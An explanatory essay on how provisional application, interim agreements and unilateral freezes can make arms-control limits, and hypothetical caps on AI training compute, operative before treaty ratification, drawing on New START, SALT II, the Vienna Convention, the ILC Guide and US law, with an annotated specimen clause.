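# Provisional application and interim agreements: making arms limits and AI limits operative before a treaty is ratified

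## The time between signing a treaty and being bound by it

When governments agree to limit a dangerous technology, they usually write the limit into a treaty, but signing the treaty does not usually put the limit into effect. Most arms treaties bind a state only after ratification, the formal international act by which the state consents to be bound. Ratification normally requires approval at home, which can take months or decades and sometimes never comes. Interim arrangements put limits into effect in the meantime. Governments can agree to apply all or part of the treaty before it enters into force, conclude a separate short agreement while they work on the full one, or individually announce that they will go no further than they already have.

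Most of the experience with this delay comes from nuclear arms control, but the problem would be the same for artificial intelligence. If several governments agreed to cap training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train an AI model, they would still need to get the cap approved at home. A developer could start and finish a large training run during a ten-month wait.

### From negotiation to entry into force

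States negotiate a treaty, sign it, obtain approval at home and ratify it before it enters into force and becomes binding as a treaty. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, went through all of these steps, and their dates are well documented.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the two presidents signed a Joint Understanding in Moscow on 6 July 2009 that gave only ranges for the limits: 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads. Between September 2009 and March 2010, negotiators in Geneva agreed on exact limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. They also added a limit of 800 on launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

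Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. A simple signature like theirs fixes the text and shows that the government intends to proceed with the treaty. It does not establish consent to be bound, as the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the official keeper of several nuclear treaties, explains. A definitive signature binds the state at once, and governments still use it for many bilateral agreements. Newspapers often blur the difference between signing a treaty and being bound by it when they call every party a "signatory".

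Domestic approval came next and took most of the time. On 22 December 2010 the US Senate voted 71 to 26 in favour, six votes more than the required two-thirds. The lower house of the Russian parliament passed the ratification law on 25 January 2011, and Russia completed its domestic process a day later.

Ratification then required only a signature. The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does; the Senate only consents. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Signs (and Ratifies) New START* (2011) made this point on 2 February 2011, the day Obama signed the American instrument of ratification. Three days later, in Munich, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov exchanged the two countries' instruments, and the treaty entered into force.

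The treaty entered into force 303 days after it was signed, and the Senate's part took 258 of those days. The whole wait was longer than the 276 days the two governments took to turn the Moscow outline into a signed treaty.

The caps also did not apply from the day the treaty entered into force. The two countries had seven years to make the reductions, so the ceilings that Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010 became due in February 2018. Notifications of changes in each side's forces began immediately, and the countries had 45 days to prepare their first declarations of data, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011), a specialist blog. A State Department timeline republished by Defence IQ dates the exchange of lists of inspectable facilities and site diagrams to May 2010, a month after signature and nine months before the treaty was in force.

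By the standards of other treaties, 303 days is quick. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states, which took until March 1970. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare in 1925 and ratified it in 1975. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, according to the guide for signatories from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for its entry into force. Because the United States is one of the 44, the Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48, was enough to keep it out of force for every state. If an AI treaty required ratification by every major developer's home state, any one of those states could block it in the same way.

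### Why governments do not bind themselves by signing

*Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011) traces the delay to a constitutional change, the decline of monarchy. A king could bind his country through an agent, and ratification only confirmed that the agent had followed his instructions. The American and French revolutions gave legislatures a share in the treaty power, and both countries began to reserve in their negotiators' credentials the right to decide on ratification after signature. Other governments protested. In 1819, John Quincy Adams had to explain to the Spanish minister that under the US Constitution no American negotiator could have unlimited powers. Eventually the protests stopped, and unratified treaties became an ordinary part of diplomacy.

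Bradley adds that even a government that could lawfully bind itself by signing may want time to study the text, gauge public reaction, or pass the laws it needs in order to comply. These are good reasons for delay, and anyone who proposes to shorten it has to address them. A limit that takes effect on signature applies before the legislature has considered it.

How long the delay lasts depends on the route. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report for Congress, describes the three main routes in the United States. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, needs ordinary legislation, passed by simple majorities in both houses and signed by the president. A sole executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement that ended the US part in the Vietnam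 War, rests on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no vote. Presidents also make agreements under the authority of treaties that the Senate has already approved. Commentators estimate that more than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements of these various kinds. The two-thirds vote that held up New START is therefore the exception in American practice, but it is the usual route for arms control, and how far a president may go without Congress on such a subject is disputed. An agreement made by any of these routes binds the United States under international law.

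### What a signature does oblige a state to do

Signing a treaty subject to ratification has one legal effect of its own, which is easy to overrate. The state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This duty comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. It also applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for others to do so, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

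The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. Its officials have told the Senate several times that Article 18 reflects customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them even if they have not joined a particular treaty.

The Convention does not define what counts as defeating a treaty's object and purpose, and Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, rank the article among the Convention's most opaque provisions. Court decisions on the question are few and old. In 1926 the Permanent Court of International Justice found that it could decide a dispute between Germany and Poland without settling what signatories owe one another. In 1928 an arbitral tribunal held a Turkish seizure of a Greek citizen's property invalid because Turkey had already signed a peace treaty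 with Greece, but Turkey had become a party to that treaty by the time of the ruling.

The drafting history points to a narrow duty. A 1935 Harvard project, which the later drafters built on, gave examples such as a state that signs away territory and then cedes it to someone else before ratifying, or one that promises the output of a forest and then destroys the forest. In such cases, ratification would come too late to be worth anything. Hersch Lauterpacht, one of four lawyers who successively led the drafting for the United Nations' International Law Commission, had in mind bad faith, a deliberate attempt to deprive the other side of what it had bargained for. The Commission wrote in 2007, in a passage Bradley quotes, that a signatory need not respect the treaty but has "merely to refrain from rendering the treaty inoperative" before it decides whether to ratify.

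Some lawyers and politicians read the duty more broadly. After the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, President Clinton maintained that his signature still bound the country not to test. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, replied that the vote had released it. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, objects on constitutional grounds that if signing a treaty obliged the United States to comply with its core terms, a president could take on by signature alone commitments that the Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve. The objection seems right, and it would apply with some force to any country where the legislature shares the treaty power.

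### Why a signed ceiling is not yet a ceiling

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at first, and to 2,250 from the beginning of 1981. But the article containing these limits, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, opens with the condition "Upon entry into force of this Treaty", and SALT II never entered into force.

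Signing the treaty in June 1979 would not have obliged a state with 2,500 launchers to dismantle any of them. The lower ceiling set for January 1981 would also have had no effect, because the treaty was still not in force. Article 18 would not have required cuts either, since a state that kept its launchers could still have scrapped the surplus on the day the treaty became binding, and so would not have made the treaty unworkable.

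Now suppose the state builds 50 more launchers. On the narrow reading this is probably still lawful, because the state can comply later by scrapping 150 launchers instead of 100. But there is a respectable argument that it is unlawful. The Polish jurist Manfred Lachs told the International Law Commission in 1965 that a state that signs a treaty to reduce armed forces and then increases its own violates its obligation not to undo the basic assumption of the deal. The Harvard project reached the same conclusion about a state that raises its tariffs after signing a treaty to lower them. Even if Lachs was right, signing at most obliges the state to stay at the 2,500 launchers it had when it signed, not to come down to the agreed 2,400.

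Unlike a state that exceeds a weapons ceiling, a state that signs a test ban and then explodes a weapon cannot reverse what it did. The claim that it has defeated the treaty's purpose is therefore stronger, although lawyers dispute even that case. A cap on AI training would probably fall between the two, because a developer that finished a run above the cap could delete the model but would keep what it had learned from training it.

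A state can also shed its Article 18 duty very easily. In 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Reagan administration considered SALT II "dead" and had told the Soviets so. In 2002 the United States wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty President Clinton had signed, and that its signature therefore created no legal obligations. Neither step required a vote or a notice period. Any restraint the United States and the Soviet Union showed on launchers after 1982 therefore had to rest on something other than their signatures on SALT II.

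### Three ways to cover the interval

Under provisional application, the negotiating states agree to apply all or part of the treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this, whether they agree in the treaty's text or separately.

An interim agreement is a separate and usually much shorter text that sets some limits while the parties negotiate a fuller treaty. The best-known example is the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which limited the missile launchers of the United States and the Soviet Union.

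Two governments can establish a freeze through matching statements, without a common legal text. Each announces that it will not exceed its current level or resume some activity, on the understanding that the other will hold back too.

They differ in where the commitment comes from, whether it binds in law and who can end it:

| | Source of the commitment | Binding in law? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
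| Signature alone (Article 18) | The signature | Yes, but only against defeating the treaty | Any signatory, by making clear that it will not join |
| Provisional application | An agreement to apply the treaty early | Yes, for the provisions applied | Normally any state, by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party |
| Interim agreement | Its own text, which each state accepts separately | Yes | It lapses on its end date; before that, a party may leave only as its terms and treaty law allow |
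| Freeze by matching statements | Each government's declared policy | No | Either government, by changing its policy |

The freeze is the quickest to set up, since a head of government can announce one in a speech, but the next head of government can legally drop it. Non-binding commitments can still carry moral and political weight, as Mulligan points out, and a government that publicly abandons one has to consider that the other side may do the same. Provisional application and interim agreements make the limit legally binding, but a government needs the authority to accept that obligation, and in many countries the legislature holds part of that authority.

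## How provisional application works under Article 25

Under Article 25(1) of the Vienna Convention, states apply a treaty or part of it "provisionally pending its entry into force" if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states "have in some other manner so agreed". Under Article 25(2), provisional application ends for a state that notifies the others "of its intention not to become a party to the treaty", unless the treaty provides otherwise or the negotiating states have agreed otherwise.

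The European Union and the United Kingdom provisionally applied their post-Brexit trade agreement from 1 January 2021, two days after signing it, until the end of April. Most uses attract far less attention and concern matters such as visas for diplomats, air routes and customs. Mik (2022), in *Provisional Application of Treaties*, cites a count of 1,783 treaties registered with the UN between 1946 and 2015 that allowed for provisional application, and 1,349 cases in which states used it. By another estimate he cites, states provisionally apply about 3 percent of the treaties they register each year.

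Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who led the later stages of drafting the Vienna Convention, saw two typical reasons for applying a treaty provisionally. Either the matter was urgent, or a parliament was almost certain to approve the treaty and the parties saw no reason to wait. Later commentators added others, including building trust between signatories to arms control treaties and protecting a delicate compromise while ratification is pending.

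Article 25 has only two paragraphs and leaves many questions open. The fullest attempt to answer them is the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), which has twelve guidelines, a commentary on each, and an annex of fifty clauses from real treaties. The Guide is not legally binding. The Commission meant most of it to describe existing law and some of it to give advice.

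### Agreeing to start early

Negotiators can write provisional application into the treaty itself, either requiring it of every signatory or letting each one opt in or out. The 1995 agreement on fish stocks that straddle national waters uses an opt-in, under which a state applies the agreement provisionally only after notifying the depositary, the treaty's official keeper, in writing. The 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining used an opt-out. States that had consented to its adoption in the UN General Assembly had to apply it provisionally from 16 November 1994 unless they had told the depositary beforehand that they would not.

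An opt-out usually brings in more states because doing nothing counts as agreement, but this also makes it weaker evidence that a government meant to commit itself. Dire Tladi, a South African member of the International Law Commission, raised this problem in a debate in May 2021, according to the *Provisional summary record of the 3517th meeting* (2021). He objected to a draft model clause that would have started provisional application on a set date without making clear how each state had consented. Close to 200 states were then negotiating a treaty on marine biodiversity, and to his knowledge Eswatini had never made a statement in the talks. He said it would be strange to treat Eswatini as having accepted the result.

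If a treaty has no clause on provisional application, states can still agree to it separately, even after they have finalised the text. Under Guideline 4, they can do this through a separate treaty, which can be as brief as an exchange of letters, or through a resolution of an international organisation or conference. In 2002, for example, the signatories of an agreement to set up a Caribbean climate change centre signed a second document committing them to apply the first among themselves while it awaited the seven ratifications it needed.

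A single state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, but its declaration has no such effect until the others accept it. The International Law Commission requires express acceptance, so a failure to object is not enough. As an example, the Commission cites Syria's declaration that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no clause on provisional application. The head of the organisation that administers the convention replied that he would have the "request" forwarded to the parties, and none of them objected. On those facts alone, the declaration would not meet the Commission's requirement.

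Article 25 mentions only "negotiating States". Guideline 3 omits the phrase because states that did not negotiate a treaty now also apply treaties provisionally. Montenegro, which became independent in 2006, did not negotiate Protocol No. 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, but it could apply parts of the protocol provisionally. Provisional application can also continue after a treaty enters into force. If a treaty enters into force after forty ratifications, a signatory that has not yet ratified can keep applying it provisionally alongside the forty parties.

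States may provisionally apply the whole treaty or only a part. A signatory of the Arms Trade Treaty, for instance, may apply just the two articles that govern arms exports. Partial application lets governments carry out a treaty's substantive obligations before setting up the institutions it creates, although they can also include a monitoring body if they want one working early.

The parties also choose the starting date. Under Guideline 5 it can be the day of signature, a fixed date, the day a state gives notice, or the day an international organisation takes a decision. Spain and Mali chose thirty days after signature for a 2007 agreement on immigration. For their 2010 free trade agreement, the EU and South Korea chose the first day of the month after both had reported completing their relevant procedures. Starting on signature removes the delay but leaves no time to issue orders or pass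 regulations. Waiting for notices gives governments that time but lets any one of them delay the start.

### From provisional "entry into force" to provisional "application"

The Commission framed its drafts as rules on provisional entry into force, although in 1962 it also used the phrase "provisional application" when dealing with how the arrangement would end. Gerald Fitzmaurice in 1956 and Waldock in 1962 both wrote of treaties that "come into force provisionally", the wording governments commonly used in treaties. The UN Secretariat's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013), a history of the article compiled from the records, traces the change to "provisional application" to an objection by the French member Paul Reuter in 1965, who thought the usual phrase "quite incorrect". In Reuter's view, states that acted on a treaty early were arranging to follow its substantive rules at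 once, not bringing the whole instrument into force with its machinery and final clauses.

Roberto Ago, an Italian member, thought the drafters were confusing two situations. In some cases a treaty enters into force on signature and lapses if a signatory then fails to ratify. In others the treaty is not in force, and a second, smaller agreement binds the states to follow some of its rules for now. Waldock considered the difference a matter of doctrine. He argued that some instrument had to be in force either way, or the states would have no legal basis for their actions. He added that states sometimes never ratified such treaties because they had already achieved the treaty's purpose.

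The Commission kept "entry into force" in its final draft of 1966, but governments replaced it with "application" at the Vienna conference that turned the draft into a convention. Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia proposed the change in 1968, and the delegates adopted it by 72 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The Czechoslovak delegate said that a treaty could hardly have two entries into force. France found provisional entry into force hard to define in law. Iraq saw no legal difference between the two except in timing.

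Some delegates wondered whether the new word had weakened the obligation. Under the basic rule of treaty law, *pacta sunt servanda*, states must perform treaties in force in good faith. Britain maintained in 1969 that this rule still covered provisionally applied treaties. India thought that states applying a treaty early owed one another only the duty not to defeat its object and purpose, which became Article 18. If India had been right, provisional application would have added very little to a signature. Yugoslavia proposed a separate article stating that provisionally applied treaties are binding, but the drafting committee left it out because it considered the point self-evident. Mik rightly calls that judgment highly questionable, since lawyers were still arguing about the legal effect of provisional application fifty years later.

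The conference adopted the article in 1969 by 87 votes to 1, with 13 abstentions.

### What "legally binding" means before entry into force

Guideline 6 settles the argument between Britain and India in Britain's favour. Provisional application produces "a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty", which states must perform in good faith. States can agree on a weaker effect, but the binding effect is the default. This matters because, as the International Law Commission notes, agreements on provisional application commonly do not specify its legal effect.

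Suppose two states sign a treaty that caps each at 1,000 missiles and agree to apply the cap provisionally. If one then deploys 1,050, its breach is an internationally wrongful act (Guideline 8). The other state can demand that it stop and repair the harm, just as it could if the treaty were in force. Without provisional application, a signatory would be bound only by Article 18 and could probably reply that it would scrap the extra 50 missiles before ratification.

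A provisionally applied treaty still does not bind states in exactly the same way as a treaty in force. The Commission's 2018 draft required states to apply the treaty "as if the treaty were in force", but its members removed those words in 2021. Tladi argued that states are bound only as far as their agreement on provisional application provides, which may be less than the full treaty. Ki-Gab Park, a South Korean member, feared that governments could abuse the phrase to get around domestic procedures. According to the final commentary, provisional application is not meant to create every right and obligation that comes with consent to be bound, and some rules of treaty law do not apply to it.

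The Commission gives no complete list of those rules, but some differences are clear:

- A state that applies a treaty provisionally has not become a party, and it does not count toward the number of ratifications the treaty needs.
- It can usually leave by sending a notification, without following the procedures that the Vienna Convention lays down for ending a treaty in force.
- Some final clauses, such as those on how states consent to be bound and when the treaty enters into force, do not depend on provisional application at all. They apply from the moment the negotiators adopt the text.

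A state applying a treaty provisionally is therefore bound by its terms as firmly as if the treaty were in force, but it is much less committed to remaining bound. If one state has ratified the treaty and another is applying it provisionally, both must respect the cap in their dealings with each other, but the second can end its obligation far more easily.

Guideline 7 deals with reservations, the statements by which a state excludes or modifies the effect of particular provisions for itself. The 2018 draft recognised that states may make them when agreeing to provisional application. By 2021 several governments had pointed out that there was almost no practice on this, and the Commission replaced the text with a sentence that leaves the question open.

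Some members defended the freedom to make reservations to provisional application in May 2021, before the wording changed. The International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3518th meeting* (2021) contains the best argument for it, from the Spanish member Concepción Escobar Hernández, although she had no strong opinion on whether the guideline should stay. She said that without this freedom, a state might carry a heavier burden before the treaty entered into force than afterwards, when its reservations would take effect. Marja Lehto of Finland pointed out that this period could be long, since the EU had taken five years to ratify its trade agreement with South Korea. A state can instead exclude the part of the treaty it dislikes from provisional application, but Lehto thought that other signatories would be better off knowing its exact reservation. Negotiators who care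 whether states can make such reservations have to settle the question in the treaty.

### Leaving by notice

The drafters changed the rule on ending provisional application several times. In 1962 the Commission provided that provisional application would continue until the treaty entered into force or the states concerned agreed to end it. The Netherlands objected that a government whose parliament had rejected a treaty needed to be able to stop applying it without the other states' agreement. The Commission then dropped the subject because it was reluctant to deal with termination in an article about entry into force. In Vienna, Belgium proposed restoring it with a right to leave by unilateral notice, as did Hungary and Poland jointly. The delegates approved the idea by 69 votes to 1, with 20 abstentions.

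The Iranian delegate complained that the right to end provisional application undermined the duty to keep promises, and the Greek delegate warned of insecurity, since a parliamentary government could change its mind. Both had a point, but this right also makes provisional application tolerable for legislatures, because their vote to reject a treaty would mean little if it could not end the treaty's application.

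The text adopted in Vienna left three questions about leaving, and the Guide resolves them to different degrees.

#### Leaving while still intending to ratify

On ending provisional application, Article 25 mentions only a state that does not intend to become a party. Under a strict reading, a government that still wanted the treaty but found early application too burdensome would have to renounce the treaty to stop applying it. Juan Manuel Gómez-Robledo, the Mexican diplomat who led the Commission's work on the Guide, proposed allowing termination "irrespective of the reason", and several members supported him.

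In the end, the Commission kept the Vienna wording in one paragraph of Guideline 9 and added another that lets a state invoke other grounds for ending provisional application if it notifies the other states. The commentary gives two examples. A state may end its provisional application of a multilateral treaty while still planning to join it. It may also stop applying the treaty only towards a state that has committed a material breach, and resume once that state has remedied the breach.

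Gómez-Robledo's version would not have required a government to give a reason. The adopted version requires it to specify its ground, but the Commission provides neither a list of acceptable grounds nor a test for them. A government that wanted to leave could therefore probably find a ground, although it would have to defend it in public. If a state announces that it will not join the treaty, it also frees itself at once from the Article 18 duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it keeps that duty if it stops provisional application and still plans to ratify.

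#### Provisional application without end

Waldock proposed in 1962 that a state could withdraw, on six months' notice, if full entry into force was "unreasonably delayed". Other members found the phrase unclear. The Soviet member, Grigory Tunkin, worried that a state could decide for itself that a delay was unreasonable and withdraw despite the treaty's terms. Waldock dropped the proposal, conceding that some treaties remained provisionally in force for as long as they lasted.

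At the Vienna conference, Ceylon, India and Austria each asked for a time limit on provisional application, also without success. In 1982 the arbitrators in a dispute between Kuwait and the oil company Aminoil thought it natural that a party could end provisional application if the final agreement was unduly delayed. Guideline 9 is probably broad enough to allow termination for that reason. But neither Article 25 nor the Guide sets an expiry date for provisional application. Unless the negotiators have written one into the treaty, a government that never submits the treaty to its legislature can go on applying it indefinitely.

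#### Notice periods

When a treaty in force has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only in some cases, and then requires twelve months' notice. In 1969 Poland proposed six months' notice for ending provisional application, but the conference did not adopt it. August Reinisch, an Austrian member of the Commission, reopened the question in 2021 by asking whether the twelve-month rule should apply by analogy. He pointed to the sixty days' notice required by the 1994 Energy Charter Treaty and by the 1947 protocol that provisionally applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

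The Commission decided against requiring advance notice to end provisional application, citing the flexibility of Article 25 and the lack of sufficient practice. According to the commentary, some treaties, such as those that set up institutions, do call for advance notice. In other cases, provisional application may end as soon as the notification arrives.

For a limit on weapons or on AI training, the lack of a notice period is the most serious weakness in the default rules. A state could prepare to exceed the cap while complying with it, notify the others on Monday, and exceed it on Tuesday without breaking any rule on leaving. The others would have no time to persuade it to stay or to respond. Negotiators can fix this by adding one sentence that sets a notice period.

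Under the last paragraph of Guideline 9, rights and obligations created during provisional application survive its end, so a state that gives notice of termination remains responsible for its past breaches. Some treaties go further. In 2009, the European Community and Jordan agreed that research projects started under provisional application would run to completion even if one side decided not to conclude the agreement.

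### Domestic law and the distrust of early application

Under Guideline 10, which follows the general law of treaties, a government that agrees to apply a treaty provisionally cannot later use its own law as an excuse for failing to do so. If the official who gave consent had no authority under the state's law to give it, Guideline 11 lets the state have that consent declared invalid only if the violation was "manifest" and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be evident to any state acting normally and in good faith, and states are not expected to know the details of each other's constitutions.

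Together, these rules can leave a government bound by international commitments that it has no power under its own law to carry out. The surest protection is not to agree to provisional application. Guideline 12 recognises another protection, a clause that limits provisional application to what each state's own law allows. The next section explains how such clauses work and the risks they carry.

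Several governments distrusted the practice for this reason. The United States, South Korea and South Vietnam proposed in 1968 to delete the article, though they did not press the proposal. Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon and Uruguay announced that their constitutions prevented them from supporting it. Greece expected conflicts between international and constitutional law. South Vietnam warned that states might commit themselves hastily, under the pressure of events, without weighing the difficulties ratification would bring.

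According to the UN Secretariat's history, Waldock professed surprise at the anxiety. He told the conference that no state had to use the procedure, so the article protected constitutions if anything. That answers a government's worry about being drawn in by other governments, but not a legislature's worry about its own government, which may be the one that wants to use the procedure. In 1965 Antonio de Luna, a Spanish member of the Commission, had praised provisional entry into force as an elegant way of overcoming the difficulties raised by constitutional requirements for ratification. A parliamentarian could read that as a warning that governments would use the procedure to avoid those requirements.

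The Commission knew of this suspicion when it wrote the Guide. It stated that the Guide creates no presumption in favour of provisional application, which is neither a substitute for entry into force nor "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". Its drafts included model clauses, but Tladi remarked that "model" implied a judgment of quality, and the final annex contains only examples from existing treaties. In its comments to the Commission, Germany wanted governments to weigh the urgency of each case and did not consider provisional application a routine clause for every treaty.

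Member states were equally careful in the UN General Assembly's resolution *Provisional application of treaties* (2021). They took note of the Guide, encouraged its widest possible dissemination, and underlined the "essentially voluntary and optional nature" of the practice. Because of these disclaimers, nobody can cite the Guide as a legal reason why a state ought to apply a treaty early. It is harder to say whether the Guide will encourage the practice anyway, because its fifty ready-made clauses probably make early application a little easier to propose, while its commentary on domestic law makes the risks easier to see.

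### A specimen clause

The following clause would suit a hypothetical treaty that sets limits in Articles 2 to 4, requires the parties to exchange data in Article 5 and creates a governing council in Article 9. The limits could apply to missile launchers or to training compute.

> 1\. Each signatory shall apply Articles 2 to 5 provisionally, beginning thirty days after the last of the states listed in the Annex has signed.

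Under this paragraph, the limits and the data exchange start early but the council does not, so the signatories have no body that could settle a dispute in the meantime. Participation is automatic because a cap does little for the states that accept it if a rival can decline it. As a result, some governments that would have signed with an opt-out will not sign. Because the limits start on the same date for all listed states, none has to restrain itself while another is still free, but one reluctant state can delay everyone. The thirty days give governments time to issue instructions, but they also give anyone planning a deployment or a training run time to rush it through before the limits apply.

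> 2\. Articles 2 to 5 bind each signatory under international law while it applies them. No signatory may make reservations to them during that time. On signing, each state declares that its own law allows it to comply.

The first sentence repeats the default in Guideline 6, which has no downside and prevents a repeat of the 1969 argument. The ban on reservations settles a question that the Commission left open, but a state that plans to make a reservation when it ratifies would face the heavier burden that Escobar Hernández described, and might stay out. The declaration assures the other signatories that they can rely on the promise, but it excludes any government that needs its legislature's approval first. A clause limiting the obligation to what each state's law permits would let such governments in, but the other signatories would be unsure what those governments had promised.

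> 3\. A signatory may stop applying Articles 2 to 5 by giving the others ninety days' written notice and stating its reasons. It need not give up its intention to ratify.

Without this paragraph, provisional application could end on the day a notice arrived. Ninety days is longer than most of the notice periods in the International Law Commission's annex. The West African energy protocol of 2003 requires sixty days, and the EU–Korea agreement allows termination from the first day of the following month. A longer period gives the other states more time to react, but it also means that a government must comply for another three months even if its legislature has voted the treaty down. The second sentence makes it easier to stop applying the treaty than under Article 25, since a government can pause without renouncing it. The negotiators would accept this to preserve the chance that a hesitant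 state ratifies, knowing that some states will pause for convenience.

> 4\. If a signatory exceeds a limit in Articles 2 to 4, any other signatory may suspend its own compliance at once, for as long as the excess lasts.

The Commission's idea of suspending a treaty only towards the state that broke it works for trade, where a government can withdraw a tariff cut from one partner and keep it for the rest. It does not work for a ceiling, because a state that builds extra launchers or trains a larger model exceeds the limit towards every other party. Paragraph 4 therefore permits full suspension, so one violation could bring down the whole arrangement. Because the council is not yet operating, each government decides for itself whether another has exceeded the limit, and could easily avoid the ninety days by making a false accusation.

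> 5\. Provisional application ends for a signatory when the treaty enters into force for it, or eighteen months after the start, whichever comes first. The signatories may extend the eighteen months once, by unanimous written agreement, for up to a year.

Ceylon, India and Austria could not get an end date like this into Article 25. The deep-seabed agreement had a similar one, with provisional application to end in November 1998 if too few states had consented to be bound by then. A deadline assures legislatures that their governments cannot apply the treaty indefinitely without them, and it puts some pressure on them to vote. But if ratification is going badly in the final months, each signatory knows when the treaty's limit will lapse and can prepare for it, and the unanimity rule lets any one of them block an extension.

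## What national law lets a government promise before ratification

A treaty can require every signatory to declare that its own law allows it to apply the limits early. Whether a government can truthfully declare this depends on who has the power to commit the country. An American president can apply an aviation agreement from the day he signs it, but a 1961 statute probably stops him from doing the same with a ceiling on missiles. A Russian president can apply either one early, provided the treaty then goes to parliament. Colombia's constitution allows early application only for some economic and commercial agreements.

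Negotiators often deal with these differences through a short limitation clause, under which each signatory applies the treaty early only so far as its own law permits. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, an agreement on energy trade and investment, contains such a clause. Awards of about $50 billion against Russia under that treaty led to eleven years of litigation in the Dutch courts, and the arbitrators and judges read the clause in three different ways.

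### How far an American president can go alone

The US Constitution does not mention provisional application. A president who agrees to apply a treaty before the Senate has voted on it needs one of the legal bases for executive agreements: his own constitutional powers, an act of Congress or an earlier treaty. The argument for the president's authority is that he may temporarily promise another government anything he could already order on one of those bases. He cannot promise early compliance that depends on a new criminal law or on money Congress has not appropriated.

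American practice fits this argument. The sample clauses collected by the International Law Commission include one from a 2005 air transport agreement with Paraguay, which applied provisionally from signature, and one from a 2011 agreement with Spain on science and technology for homeland security, which also applied provisionally from signature, "consistent with each Party's domestic law". In 2004 the United States made agreements with Liberia and the Marshall Islands on stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction at sea. Both agreements let either government stop provisional application at any time and required each to tell the other immediately about any constraint on it. Judging by their subjects, none of the four agreements limits the weapons that American forces may hold.

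Curtis Bradley objects that a broad reading of Article 18 would let a president take on by signature what the Constitution reserves for two-thirds of the Senate. His objection has more force against provisional application, which obliges the country to carry the treaty out. The Senate's power to refuse consent does not fully answer the objection, because a vote against a treaty does not end provisional application internationally. A notice to the other states does, and in the United States the president sends it. If the Senate never votes, which happens more often than outright rejection, the president has no refusal to act on, and early application continues until he or the treaty ends it.

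### Section 303(b) and militarily significant limits

Congress has restricted how the US government can commit to arms limits. Section 303(b) of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which appears in the US Code under *Policy formulation* (2021), prohibits any action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" that would oblige the country to cut or cap its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner". The exceptions are action under the president's treaty-making power in Article II of the Constitution and action that Congress has authorised through "further affirmative legislation".

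A president would have only a weak argument that negotiating and signing a treaty let him apply a missile ceiling provisionally under the treaty-making power. The constitutional clause that the statute cites makes the president's power to conclude treaties depend on the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so he has only part of that power before they vote.

A president has a better argument in the words "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". Read literally, they restrict only what a president does under a statute, so a president who relied on the Constitution alone could claim that the prohibition did not apply. But the two exceptions would have little purpose if a president could avoid the prohibition by not citing a statute. Congress plainly wanted a vote of some kind before the country accepted a binding limit on its forces. American courts tend to leave such disputes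 to the president and Congress, so a president who took the literal view would probably face a political fight rather than a court ruling.

The statute still lets a president make some promises before ratification. The word "obligate" excludes political commitments, which is one reason governments use them for freezes. Congress also left "militarily significant" undefined. A duty to exchange data or admit visitors would probably not count as a limit on armaments, so a president could apply a treaty's transparency articles from signature and leave the ceilings until later. It is doubtful that the statute would cover a cap on privately trained AI models, which are not obviously armaments.

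The quickest lawful way to put the ceilings themselves into effect is a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. Congress passed one in 1972 to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement. Section 303(b) thus lets the president avoid the two-thirds vote, but he still needs Congress's approval.

### The seabed agreement, 1994 to 1998

One American example of provisional application is the 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining. The United States had stayed out of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea largely because of its deep seabed rules, which the agreement rewrote. The convention was due to enter into force on 16 November 1994, so the negotiators provided for the agreement to apply provisionally from the same date. States were to apply it "in accordance with their national or internal laws and regulations", a mild limitation clause. President Clinton sent the convention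 and the agreement to the Senate in October 1994.

The United States applied the agreement provisionally from November 1994. The agreement entered into force in 1996, after enough other states had ratified it. States that had not ratified it could remain provisional members of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates seabed mining, until November 1998 at the latest. The Senate did not consent by then, and the United States' provisional membership lapsed.

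This is a useful but limited precedent for presidential authority. A president committed the country to a multilateral treaty regime for four years without a Senate vote. But nobody was yet mining the deep seabed commercially, so the commitment required very little of the country, and it did not affect the armed forces. It is better evidence for the value of an end date, because the president could not extend provisional membership past 1998 and senators did not have to vote against the agreement to get the country out of it.

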